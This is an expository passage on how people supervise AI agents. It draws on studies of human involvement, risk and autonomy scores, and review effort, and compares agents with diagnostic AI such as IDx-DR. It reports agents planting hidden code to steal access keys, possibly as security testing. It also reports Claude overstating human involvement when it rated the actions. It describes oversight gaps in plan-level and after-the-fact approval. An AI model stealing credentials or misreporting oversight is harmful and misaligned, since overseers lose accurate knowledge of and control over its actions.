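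Evidence on how people supervise AI agents gives some support to the claim that higher stakes keep a clinician in the loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 actions by agents built on the company's models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Looking up patients' medical records scored 4.4 out of 10 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy.

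Other results in the same study point the other way. A human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One of the riskiest groups of actions, planting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic suspects that much of this was security testing. Anthropic's model Claude made all these ratings, and staff checks found that it had sometimes reported a human where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high.

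Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can test the result and usually undo it. Retinal screening also benefited from having errors that people could count and had a chance to correct. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work takes more effort in medicine, law and finance. In interviews and surveys for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also cared whether they could undo an action, but how closely they watched an agent depended on trust, time and tiredness as well as risk.

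The number of humans in the loop is a poor measure of safety. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) studied 86 systems in use and found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. That figure doesn't measure how good the checking was or how much effort it took. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

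The question of what the person in the loop can see and still change applies to both diagnostic AI and AI agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's general plan can't catch a mistake in the details, and that asking for approval after an irreversible action only notifies the person. Similarly, a family doctor who receives an IDx-DR result can act on it but can't check it.
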